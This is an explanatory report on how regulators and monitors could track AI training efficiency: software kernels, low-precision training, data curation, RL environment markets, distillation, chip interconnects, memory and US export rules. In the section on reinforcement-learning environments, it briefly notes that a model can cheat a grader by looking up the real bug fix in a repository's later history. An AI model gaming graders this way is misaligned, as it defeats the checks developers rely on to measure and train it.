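Experts' hand-tuned code still tends to come first. In March 2026, FlashAttention-4 ran up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version on the B200. By October, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) had reported a version built with an extension of Triton that beat FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average, although it was slightly slower in one of the four kinds of test.

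Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021, greatly reduced the computing resources needed to adapt a finished model to a new task. It keeps each original matrix fixed and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, if the thin matrices have a short side of 16, the developer trains 262,144 parameters instead of 67 million, or 0.4% as many.

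Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 gigabytes of memory by ZeRO's accounting. LoRA needs roughly an eighth as much, with 140 gigabytes for the frozen parameters and about 4 for the corrections. Both totals exclude the memory used for intermediate results.

The FLOP count falls much less, from about 6 to 4 per parameter per token, because the text still has to pass forwards and backwards through the whole model. LoRA therefore mainly reduces the number of chips a person needs. Adapting the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can do in less than a day. That is too little compute to reach any compute threshold.

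### From 32-bit to 4-bit numbers

A number with fewer bits takes less time to move and less circuitry to multiply. Developers first switched most of the arithmetic from 32 to 16 bits but kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters so that small changes would not be lost to rounding. Training in 8 bits came next. DeepSeek was among the early users, and the practice was common by 2025. Nvidia's current chips multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The GB200 multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, and the GB300 multiplies them six times as fast.

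Four bits can represent only 15 different values: 0, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, makes this workable by giving every block of 16 numbers its own scale. If the largest number in a block is 12, the software divides the block by 2 so that 12 becomes 6. A 4.4 in the same block becomes 2.2, which must be rounded to 2 or 3. For gradients, the software rounds at random, to 2 with 80% probability and to 3 with 20%, so that the average is correct. Always rounding down would push training slightly in one direction. Before rounding some of the matrices, the software also mixes their numbers together, because one very large value would otherwise force its neighbours towards zero.

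The first long public test of 4-bit training was Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), which trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit version's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were almost identical, at 62.58% for the 4-bit model and 62.62% for the 8-bit one. The 4-bit model's coding average was lower, at 56.7% compared with 59.5%, which Nvidia suspected was due to noise in the tests.

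Larger models seem to lose less from 4-bit training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of just under 1% relative to 16-bit training for a model with 3 billion active parameters, and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 55 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia did not train a full 16-bit version for comparison. Instead, it switched copies of the model to 16-bit training at three points, trained each for 74 billion tokens, and found an average gap below 0.4%. This is a weaker test than comparing two complete runs, because each copy keeps any effects of the earlier 4-bit training.

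Putting every layer in 4 bits can make a long training run fail. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens unless the last 15% of its layers stayed in 16 bits. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model that trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting its first or last layers from 4-bit arithmetic, so not every model needs that protection. The 4-bit recipe also makes a large difference. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), six 4-bit versions of the same 8-billion-parameter training run ended with losses between 0.87% and 2.88% above the 16-bit version.

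A gap in loss can be converted into the extra compute needed to close it. In Nvidia's 2025 tests, an earlier 4-bit format called MXFP4 ended with a loss about one percentage point worse than NVFP4 and needed 36% more tokens to catch up. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.4% would take about 13% more tokens. The rate comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model and could be quite different at larger scale. It also matters only to a developer who cares about loss itself. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that when Nvidia switched a model to 8 bits late in training, the loss improved but the task scores did not.

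The speed gain in practice is much smaller than the chip's specification suggests. *Dory1.0-4B* reports that 4-bit training was about 20% faster end to end than 16-bit training. If the multiplications done in 4-bit became four times as fast and nothing else changed, this implies that they had taken only about 22% of the original running time. Attention, the optimiser and communication between chips mostly stay in longer formats. This may change, since *FLAMIA* (2026) already uses 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic for attention during training.

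### The same cluster, up to twice the compute

Suppose a developer runs the earlier example's cluster of 16,000 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, the total is:

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

The table changes only the software and the number format.

| Case | Peak per chip (FLOP per second) | Utilisation | Total FLOP |
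|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 10^15 | 40% | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit, better software | 10^15 | 55% | 6.8 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit, same utilisation | 2 × 10^15 | 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit, lower utilisation | 2 × 10^15 | 24% | 6.0 × 10^25 |

In the third case, the total is half a percent short of California's threshold of 10^26 after 90 days and crosses it about ten hours later, even though the developer has not bought any chips.

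That case is optimistic, because with faster arithmetic the chip spends more of its time waiting for data. Fan and colleagues achieved roughly the 24% in the last row when training in 8 bits, if the GB300's 16-bit peak is close to the 2.25 × 10^15 that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives for a sister chip, the B300. On that estimate, switching to 8 bits adds about 20% rather than 100%.

### Whether a FLOP count should weight precision

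European and Californian law count every operation equally, whatever its bit length. The US export-control rating adjusts for bit length, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the length scores the same. This suits a rule about hardware, because a manufacturer can't change a chip's rating much just by adding a shorter number format.

Weighting training totals by bits would be a mistake. By the rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens), Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If all of that had been 4-bit arithmetic, a regulator counting in 16-bit equivalents would record only a quarter of it. Yet the shorter format made the model less than 0.4% worse. Under a weighted threshold of 10^25, a developer could perform almost 4 × 10^25 4-bit operations without crossing it.

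A fairer weight would reflect how much the model learns per operation. The 36% figure implies that an MXFP4 operation is worth about 0.74 of an NVFP4 one. But the spread among the six 4-bit versions suggests that a regulator would need a separate weight for each recipe and need to revise it whenever someone improved the rounding.

An unweighted count of operations, reported with the number format, is simpler and harder to game than a weighted one. If the regulator can get parameter and token counts from the developer, the rule of thumb for estimating compute from them gives the same answer at any precision or utilisation, and it excludes recomputation such as FlashAttention's. The number format matters most to outsiders who have to estimate compute from chip counts.

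### Records a monitor can keep

Public releases take the least effort to track. A monitor can log each new version of PyTorch, Megatron-LM, FlashAttention and Nvidia's low-precision library, with the claimed speed-up, the chip and the baseline. Watching for large experiments would not replace this log. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining techniques behind two leading open models and found that 9 had taken a negligible amount of FLOP to develop. ZeRO was one of the 9, although testing it took hundreds of chips. About half of the 36 could have been developed under a compute cap as low as the amount used to train GPT-2.

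Release logs miss what companies keep private, and Barnett's catalogue has the same gap because it covers only open models. Private kernels may become more common now that AI agents can write them. *AVO* (2026), for instance, describes agents that search for faster attention kernels. A company with its own agents needs public code less and has less reason to publish improvements.

Adoption is harder to measure than release. Download counts are convenient but unreliable. Automated test systems download the same package every time they run, which can greatly inflate the count, while a large developer may download a package once, copy it to an internal server and use it on 100,000 chips. Technical reports on finished models come out later but are more reliable, because they often include the number format and the training software. A monitor could repeat Barnett's exercise each year and record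 how long each technique took to get from publication into a leading model.

Utilisation depends on which peak speed a run is measured against, so reports need to state the peak used. Fan and colleagues' 1,060 trillion FLOP per second is about 47% of the chip's 16-bit peak but about 24% of its 8-bit peak, and a fast 4-bit run measured against the 16-bit peak could exceed 100%. Programs can also count FLOP differently, which is why Fan and colleagues compared their software with a PyTorch-based rival in tokens per second. Interruptions lower utilisation too. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady running but 18% when it includes the slow periods after restarts.

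Even accurately reported utilisation can fall while throughput per chip rises. Narayanan and colleagues reported 52% utilisation in 2021, or about 163 trillion FLOP per second per chip. The 2026 throughput is 6.5 times as high, but utilisation halved because the chips' peak throughput rose faster. A monitor should therefore ask for tokens per second per chip, the number of active parameters, the chip model and the number format, and calculate utilisation itself.

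The best check on all of this is to rerun a fixed job. The monitor chooses one model, one type of chip and one set of text, installs the current public software every few months, and records speed and loss. Any gain must come from software. Results on old chips will understate progress, because developers write new kernels for new hardware. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the 8-bit speed-ups in FlashAttention-3 don't work on the A100 generation. The job therefore has to move to a new chip from time to time, running on both chips for a while so that the monitor can link the two series.

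A weak baseline can make a kernel look better than it is. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) tested kernels written by AI agents and found that their gains shrink when they are compared with the fastest existing alternative in each case. For one group of very short tasks, an apparent doubling in speed came mainly from slow start-up code in the rival software, and the kernels themselves were nearly equal in speed.

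Short reruns are also an unreliable way to test number formats. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. To reproduce the failure they saw after 300 billion tokens, a monitor would need about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly a week on 64 H100s at 40% utilisation.

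## Tracking data pipelines

Rerunning a fixed training job to measure software progress misses gains from better training data, because the text is the same every time. A monitor can measure those gains by changing the text and holding everything else fixed. For small models, gains from data have probably been larger than the gains the fixed job measures. Developers treat their methods for choosing text as trade secrets, so most public knowledge comes from a few open datasets.

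### From web page to training set

Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots running since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) processed 96 of these snapshots and tested each step by training small models that differed only in their data.

| Step in building FineWeb | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction and basic filters | 36 trillion |
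| Removal of near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Rules about punctuation, short lines and repetition | 15 trillion |
| Classifier for educational value (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

Text extraction pulls the readable part out of a page's code. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text, but this text includes a lot of menus and boilerplate. Models learned more from text that the team extracted from the raw pages.

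To find near-duplicates, the software breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. If two pages have a fraction s of these runs in common, each fingerprint matches with probability s. The software counts the pages as duplicates when all 8 fingerprints match in at least one group:

probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

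Pages that share half their runs match about 5% of the time. The rate rises to 77% for pages that share three-quarters of their runs, and pages that share 90% almost always match.

Removing more duplicates did not produce better data. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, which left only 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the model. In a 2013 snapshot, the 10% of the text that survived was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots, while a lot of junk appears only once. Practice still varies, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later open pipeline that removes exact copies across 104 snapshots. Outsiders therefore learn very little from knowing only that a developer "removed duplicates".

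The quality classifier discards the most data. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a model that takes much less compute to run to imitate the ratings, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages that scored at least 3.

FineWeb's developers trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters, one on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb and the other on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. Each run took about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Running the classifier that selected FineWeb-Edu's text took 6,000 H100-hours, more than twice what either training run would need at 40% utilisation. The usual formula for training compute doesn't count those hours.

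The choice of test can determine whether a new dataset looks better or worse than an existing one. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on the next-best public dataset needed 300 billion, or about eight times the compute, to match it. But the model trained on ordinary FineWeb was better at predicting forum posts and general web pages, so a monitor tracking loss on that kind of text would have recorded FineWeb-Edu as worse.

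*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports 416 experiments with fixed training recipes, and found that changing only the details of the classifier used to select web pages could move MMLU scores from 35% to 44%. The best classifier was a simple program that looks at pairs of words. It was trained to prefer text resembling answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum for plain explanations, and it worked better than asking a language model to judge each page.

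The last step is mixing, in which developers combine web text with sources such as Wikipedia, books and code. Mixing improved three weaker web datasets but made Li and colleagues' best one slightly worse. A monitor therefore can't estimate a pipeline's total gain by adding up the gains from its steps.

The final DataComp-LM model, with 7 billion parameters, performed about as well as Llama 3 8B on an average of 53 tests and used 6.6 times less compute. Some of that gap is unrelated to data quality, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on extra text to make inference cheaper. Public pipelines are still improving. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) matched the DataComp-LM dataset's score with 34.4% less compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.5 times.

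### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated, such as invented maths problems with worked solutions. Using a stronger model's synthetic data to train a weaker one is a form of distillation. Developers can also distil a model's long reasoning into a version that reasons less before answering. Building FineWeb-Edu also involved something close to distillation, since Llama 3's ratings determined which pages were included, even though Llama 3 wrote none of them.

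Distillation can make compute figures misleading. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. This looks like a 33-fold efficiency gain, but including the compute used to train BERT brings the total to 103% of the original.

The 3% figure is the right one for estimating how many groups could afford to copy an existing capability, but predicting when a new capability will arrive requires including the teacher's compute. Ho points out that a developer whose largest run was 10^25 FLOP can't use distillation to get beyond what a run of that size makes possible.

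### Reinforcement-learning environments and their prices

Developers need tasks that can be scored automatically to train models with reinforcement learning. A task is an instruction plus a grader, usually a program that checks the result. The environment is whatever the model can act on while attempting the task. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at start-ups and AI companies for Epoch AI's newsletter. Their examples of environments include a code repository where the model has to fix a bug so that the tests pass, and a copy of Airbnb's website where it has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

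The model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because there is no better attempt to reinforce. Buyers therefore want tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of solving a task at least once in 64 attempts, but at 0.1% the chance is only 6%. A developer may also drop a task when the success rate reaches about 70%, so part of the spending on environments is a recurring cost.

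Graders also have to be hard to cheat. For example, a model can pass the tests in a code repository by looking up the real fix in the project's later history. Barber and Denain's interviewees said this kind of problem was their main concern about quality.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, puts the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees, and exclusive rights multiply a price by four or five. The start-up Mechanize estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute. A task priced between $200 and $2,000 would therefore make up between 8% and 45% of the combined cost of task and compute.

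Total spending is much harder to estimate. Barber and Denain cite a report that, as of September 2025, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions a year. In-house work and environments for other subjects could explain part of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. Both figures are small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

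The wider market for training data is easier to see. Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour for this kind of training work by October.

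China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general.

A fairly small purchase of training tasks may improve a model substantially. Mercor trained an open Chinese model, Qwen3.5, on 1,928 tasks and reported that its success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At ordinary prices, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Mercor sells such tasks, and the test tasks probably resembled the training tasks, so the result doesn't establish a broad improvement.

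### The Patel and Han experiment

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han published an experiment that measures the gains from data and from model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while UltraFineWeb relies on a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

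The study used five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation would finish the largest run in about seven hours. At each budget, the study varied the model's size to find the most efficient one for each combination. Pretraining losses could not be compared because the datasets contained different text, so the models were scored on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

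With the 2025 dataset, it took 12.0 times less compute to match the score that the 2019 dataset reached at 10^19 FLOP. The same comparison for model recipes gave a 3.7-fold reduction. These gains average 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold a year for recipes.

Patel and Han measured the joint improvement from data and models at 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two separate gains would give. They call the two kinds of gain mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. But effects that add up in test scores do not necessarily multiply in compute. The 88% also comes from a grid with only one training run for each combination of data and model.

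The choice of tests affected the ranking here too. The Pile, a mixed collection that includes scientific papers, code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, though its multiplier involved extrapolation. Patel and Han suspect that such material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have come out ahead on a coding test.

Patel and Han caution that their result may not apply to large models. Small models have little capacity, so they gain a lot when developers remove poor text, but a large model may be able to learn from the good text even if the poor text stays in. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it dozens of times.

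They also think the 3.7-fold figure understates the value of model research, whose main contribution was to make larger training runs possible. Techniques that keep long runs stable or save memory show little benefit at 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold. The experiment left out post-training, synthetic data and material written by paid experts.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) supports the point about small models. It compares models trained on samples of raw Common Crawl text with models trained on filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long it was trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text after enough passes over it. Adding pages with their words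 in random order helped too.

Mohri and colleagues estimate from how the crossover point moved with scale that the full raw archive would start to beat a moderately filtered one at around 10^30 FLOP. That is a thousand times the 10^27 that David Sacks attributed to leading models. Filtering is therefore likely to remain useful for years, though the gain could be much smaller than 12-fold for a frontier model, and nobody has published an experiment that tests this.

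### Millidge's argument and Ho's doubts

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed an experiment like this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and bet that most of the gain would come from the datasets. Forecasters usually divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute doesn't explain. Millidge thinks data should be a third category, and that it accounts for a large fraction of the progress forecasters call algorithmic.

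The main evidence that data matters is that models have improved with little change in design. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares this to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth. Two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, also had revenue of around $1 billion each, presumably because developers found their data useful.

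Millidge admits that the argument rests on experience, not detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison is weaker than it looks because Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better targeted. The exam analogy can also count against the argument, since some of the gain may be limited to the skills that developers measure. Millidge makes an exception for reinforcement learning, an important algorithmic advance that still depended heavily on good data.

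Ho finds the argument partly persuasive. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Ho's best guess for the yearly efficiency gain implies that the newer model is about a million times more efficient. Their designs aren't different enough to explain that. Synthetic data and distillation could explain much of it, but some studies that try to exclude both still find very fast progress. Ho isn't convinced that these explanations account for the full gain.

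Another explanation is that a few changes in model design become more valuable as training runs grow. In one experiment that Ho cites, the Transformer's advantage over an older design rose from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Forecasters would count that growing advantage as a series of new inventions. This explanation is also incomplete, because models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, and better data explains that improvement more easily.

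Patel and Han's result fits Millidge's view for small pretrained models and easy tests. It doesn't cover the synthetic and expert-written data that Millidge considers most important, and a joint gain of 15-fold over six years is far less than a millionfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, contains a guess that better data has brought an 8-fold gain since GPT-2. That guess is one of four factors that the essay fits to a known total, so it adds little independent support.

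### Building a record of data progress

Repeating the crossed experiment every year would give monitors their first regular measure of data progress. Running all 49 combinations at 10^21 FLOP each, a hundred times the original maximum, would take about 34,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly $100,000 at $3 an hour. Repeat runs and different model sizes might multiply the cost by ten.

At larger scales, the monitor could train only the four corners of the grid, pairing the old and new data with the old and new recipes. One set of four runs at 10^22 FLOP would cost about $85,000. If the gain from data shrinks between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP while the gain from models grows, the monitor shouldn't use the small-model results in estimates for the frontier. The design also needs coding and maths tests, an unfiltered dataset for comparison, and some synthetic data.

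Small runs should be enough to identify the better public datasets, but measuring the size of the gain requires larger runs. Li and colleagues compared ten curation methods and found that scores at 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 7 billion. For models with 3 billion parameters, the correlation with the 7-billion scores was 0.98.

Spending can provide earlier signs than finished models, especially when a monitor breaks it down by subject. Job advertisements for experts are public, and a sudden demand for lawyers or biologists suggests which skills developers are training next. A useful data series would record suppliers' revenue from model developers, hourly pay, prices per task and the number of tasks in each field. It should also include prices for recordings of people at work. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, puts the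 price of one complete recording at about 10,000 yuan.

The series has to cover more than one country. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and is seeking Chinese model developers as clients. Environments for cybersecurity or biology should have their own entry, although the reporting that EconoTimes summarises did not establish that any American supplier had sold them to Chinese labs.

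A monitor with access to developers can ask for data provenance, a record of where the training material came from and what happened to it. For web text, the record should give the number of tokens before and after each processing step, the classifier used, and the number of passes over the data. For synthetic data, it should name the model that generated the data. For reinforcement learning, it should give the number of tasks by subject and supplier. A distilled model's entry should list the teacher's training compute separately, because adding it to each student's total would count the same compute more than once.

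### Private datasets and hidden teachers

The crossed experiment can use only data that the monitor can get. Li and colleagues note that even developers who release their models' parameters, such as Meta and Mistral, don't release the training sets. The gap between public and private data could widen for years without changing the experiment's results.

Spending records are similarly incomplete. Barber and Denain heard that developers were doing substantially more of this work in-house, where it doesn't appear in suppliers' accounts, and companies with popular products can build tasks from their own users' activity. Spending is also a poor measure of data quality. 虎嗅网 reports that developers have begun testing what each purchase adds to a model and blacklisting suppliers whose data is very poor.

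Distillation leaves even less evidence. A developer can collect a rival model's answers through ordinary paid access, rewrite them and mix them with other text. If the student model later sounds like the teacher, that is weak evidence of distillation, because the student could have learned the style from AI-generated text on the web. When the same company owns both models, outsiders may see no transaction at all. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If a company keeps the teacher private, a surprisingly good small model may be the first public sign that a much larger one exists.

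## Tracking interconnects, memory and training across sites

Training text can change hands without leaving a public trace. Memory and the links between chips should be easier to monitor because they are physical goods that somebody has to make and install, but deciding what to measure is hard. The United States used link speed in its first rule on AI chips in 2022 and dropped that measure a year later. Since then, researchers have learned to train one model at several sites while sending very little data between them.

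### Why chips exchange results at every step

Under data parallelism, groups of chips train copies of one model on different text. At every step, they must average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy, or the copies would drift apart. The standard averaging method sends data totaling roughly twice the size of the gradients through each participant's link at every step (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026).

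Splitting a single copy of a model across chips adds traffic. Chips that share a layer exchange partial results as they compute it, and chips that hold successive layers pass outputs from one to the next. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token also travels to the chips that hold its experts. Engineers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links.

Network engineers quote speeds in bits, and 8 bits make a byte. The table shows how long one link of each kind would take to move 200 gigabytes, the size of a 100-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter.

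| Link | Speed in one direction | Time for 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a server (NVLink on an H100) | 450 GB per second | 0.4 seconds |
| Between servers in a data centre (InfiniBand) | 50 GB per second per chip | 4 seconds |
| Between sites, 100 gigabits per second | 12.5 GB per second | 16 seconds |
| Between sites, 5 gigabits per second | 0.6 GB per second | 5 minutes |
| Home internet upload, 60 megabits per second | 0.0075 GB per second | 7 hours |

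Inside a data centre, thousands of links work at once and each carries only a slice of the model, so real exchanges are much quicker there. Between sites, there may be only one link.

Every chip also has to wait for the slowest one. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and Avraham and colleagues note that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

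### Memory and packaging

The large memory beside an AI processor is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips with wires running vertically through the silicon. The manufacturer uses a form of advanced packaging to mount the processor and several stacks on a shared base that carries thousands of fine connections. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the packaging for leading AI chips.

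The number of AI chips that can reach customers is the smallest of three numbers: finished processors, memory stacks divided by stacks per chip, and packaging capacity. An H100 has five working memory stacks and a B200 has eight, so a million stacks are enough for 200,000 H100s but only 125,000 B200s. A monitor who counted only processors would overestimate output whenever memory was short.

Memory speed also limits what a finished chip can do. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs to do about 300 operations on each byte it loads to stay busy. Training usually does enough, but generating text for one user takes only two operations for each 2-byte parameter the chip reads, or one per byte. The same limit slows reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), generating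 the model's attempts takes more chip-hours than the backward pass that learns from them, even though the backward pass needs twice the FLOP.

Fast links let chips pool their memory. Eight H100s in a server have 0.64 terabytes between them, while Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 chips with about 14 terabytes in total. A model with 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes 2 terabytes, so it fits in the rack but not in the server. A register that lists both in "H100 equivalents" won't show this difference.

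### US export rules as a test of measures

The US rule of October 2022 required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip had both a rating (trillions of operations per second × bits per operand) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. By November, Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

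In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped link speed from its export control criteria. Any chip rated 4,800 or higher now needed a licence, as did lower-rated chips with a high rating per square millimetre of silicon. Without this density test, buyers could have built large systems out of many small, efficient chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a rating of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which chips of its density needed a licence.

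| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | Links (GB per second, both directions) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads memory about 20% faster. It is poor for pretraining but good for generating text, which became more important as developers spent more on reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

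The Commerce Department added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls in December 2024, requiring licences for stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips. But the rule covered stacks sold separately, not those already mounted beside a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 in China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, but that summer it agreed to let sales resume.

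The rules are now based on a chip's rating, density and memory speed. Under a January 2026 change, the department considers applications for China case by case if the chip's rating is below 21,000 and its total memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a rating of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits. The terms for China had changed several times in the previous nine months, so the current Commerce Control List is the best source for exact thresholds.

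Nvidia twice designed a chip to fit just under the limit, and whatever the rule didn't measure stayed fast or got faster. The evidence was in Nvidia's specifications for the A800, and the department took almost a year to act on it. Before publishing a rule, a regulator can design on paper the best chip that would still be legal and estimate how well it would train models and how well it would run them.

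### How DeepSeek-V3 trained on slower links

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, so its technical report from December 2024 shows what the 2022 limit on links achieved. The model has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Links inside each server delivered about 160 gigabytes per second in one direction, and the network between servers delivered 50. In most layers, the model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, which DeepSeek had spread over 64 chips in 8 servers. Left alone, the chips would have spent about as long on this traffic as on computation. DeepSeek's engineers made several changes:

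- They allowed each token to visit at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network once per server, then reaches its experts over the faster links inside.
- They interleaved two streams of work, so that the chips computed on one while data for the other was travelling.
- They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic.
- They avoided splitting individual layers across chips, which needs the fastest links of all, and saved memory in other ways.

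DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the total was 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, an average of about 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip. That is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak or 17% of its 8-bit peak. Fan and colleagues at Nvidia reached about 24% of the 8-bit peak, using chips with much faster links and over a year of further software work. The slower links probably slowed DeepSeek's training but did not prevent it.

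DeepSeek-V3 can be read as a sign that export controls failed, since it was among the best open models when it came out. Barnett argues that the controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough hardware to develop new techniques. DeepSeek itself had developed 5 of the 17 techniques that Barnett lists for the model, though that share may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

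Compute may still have held DeepSeek back. Meta had used eight times as many chips for its largest Llama 3 model, all with full-speed links. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The chip-hours in the technical report also leave out earlier research and failed experiments. Barnett's own figures suggest that such research needs more chips over time. If the trend continues, a typical new technique in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop, and a limit at that level might slow progress.

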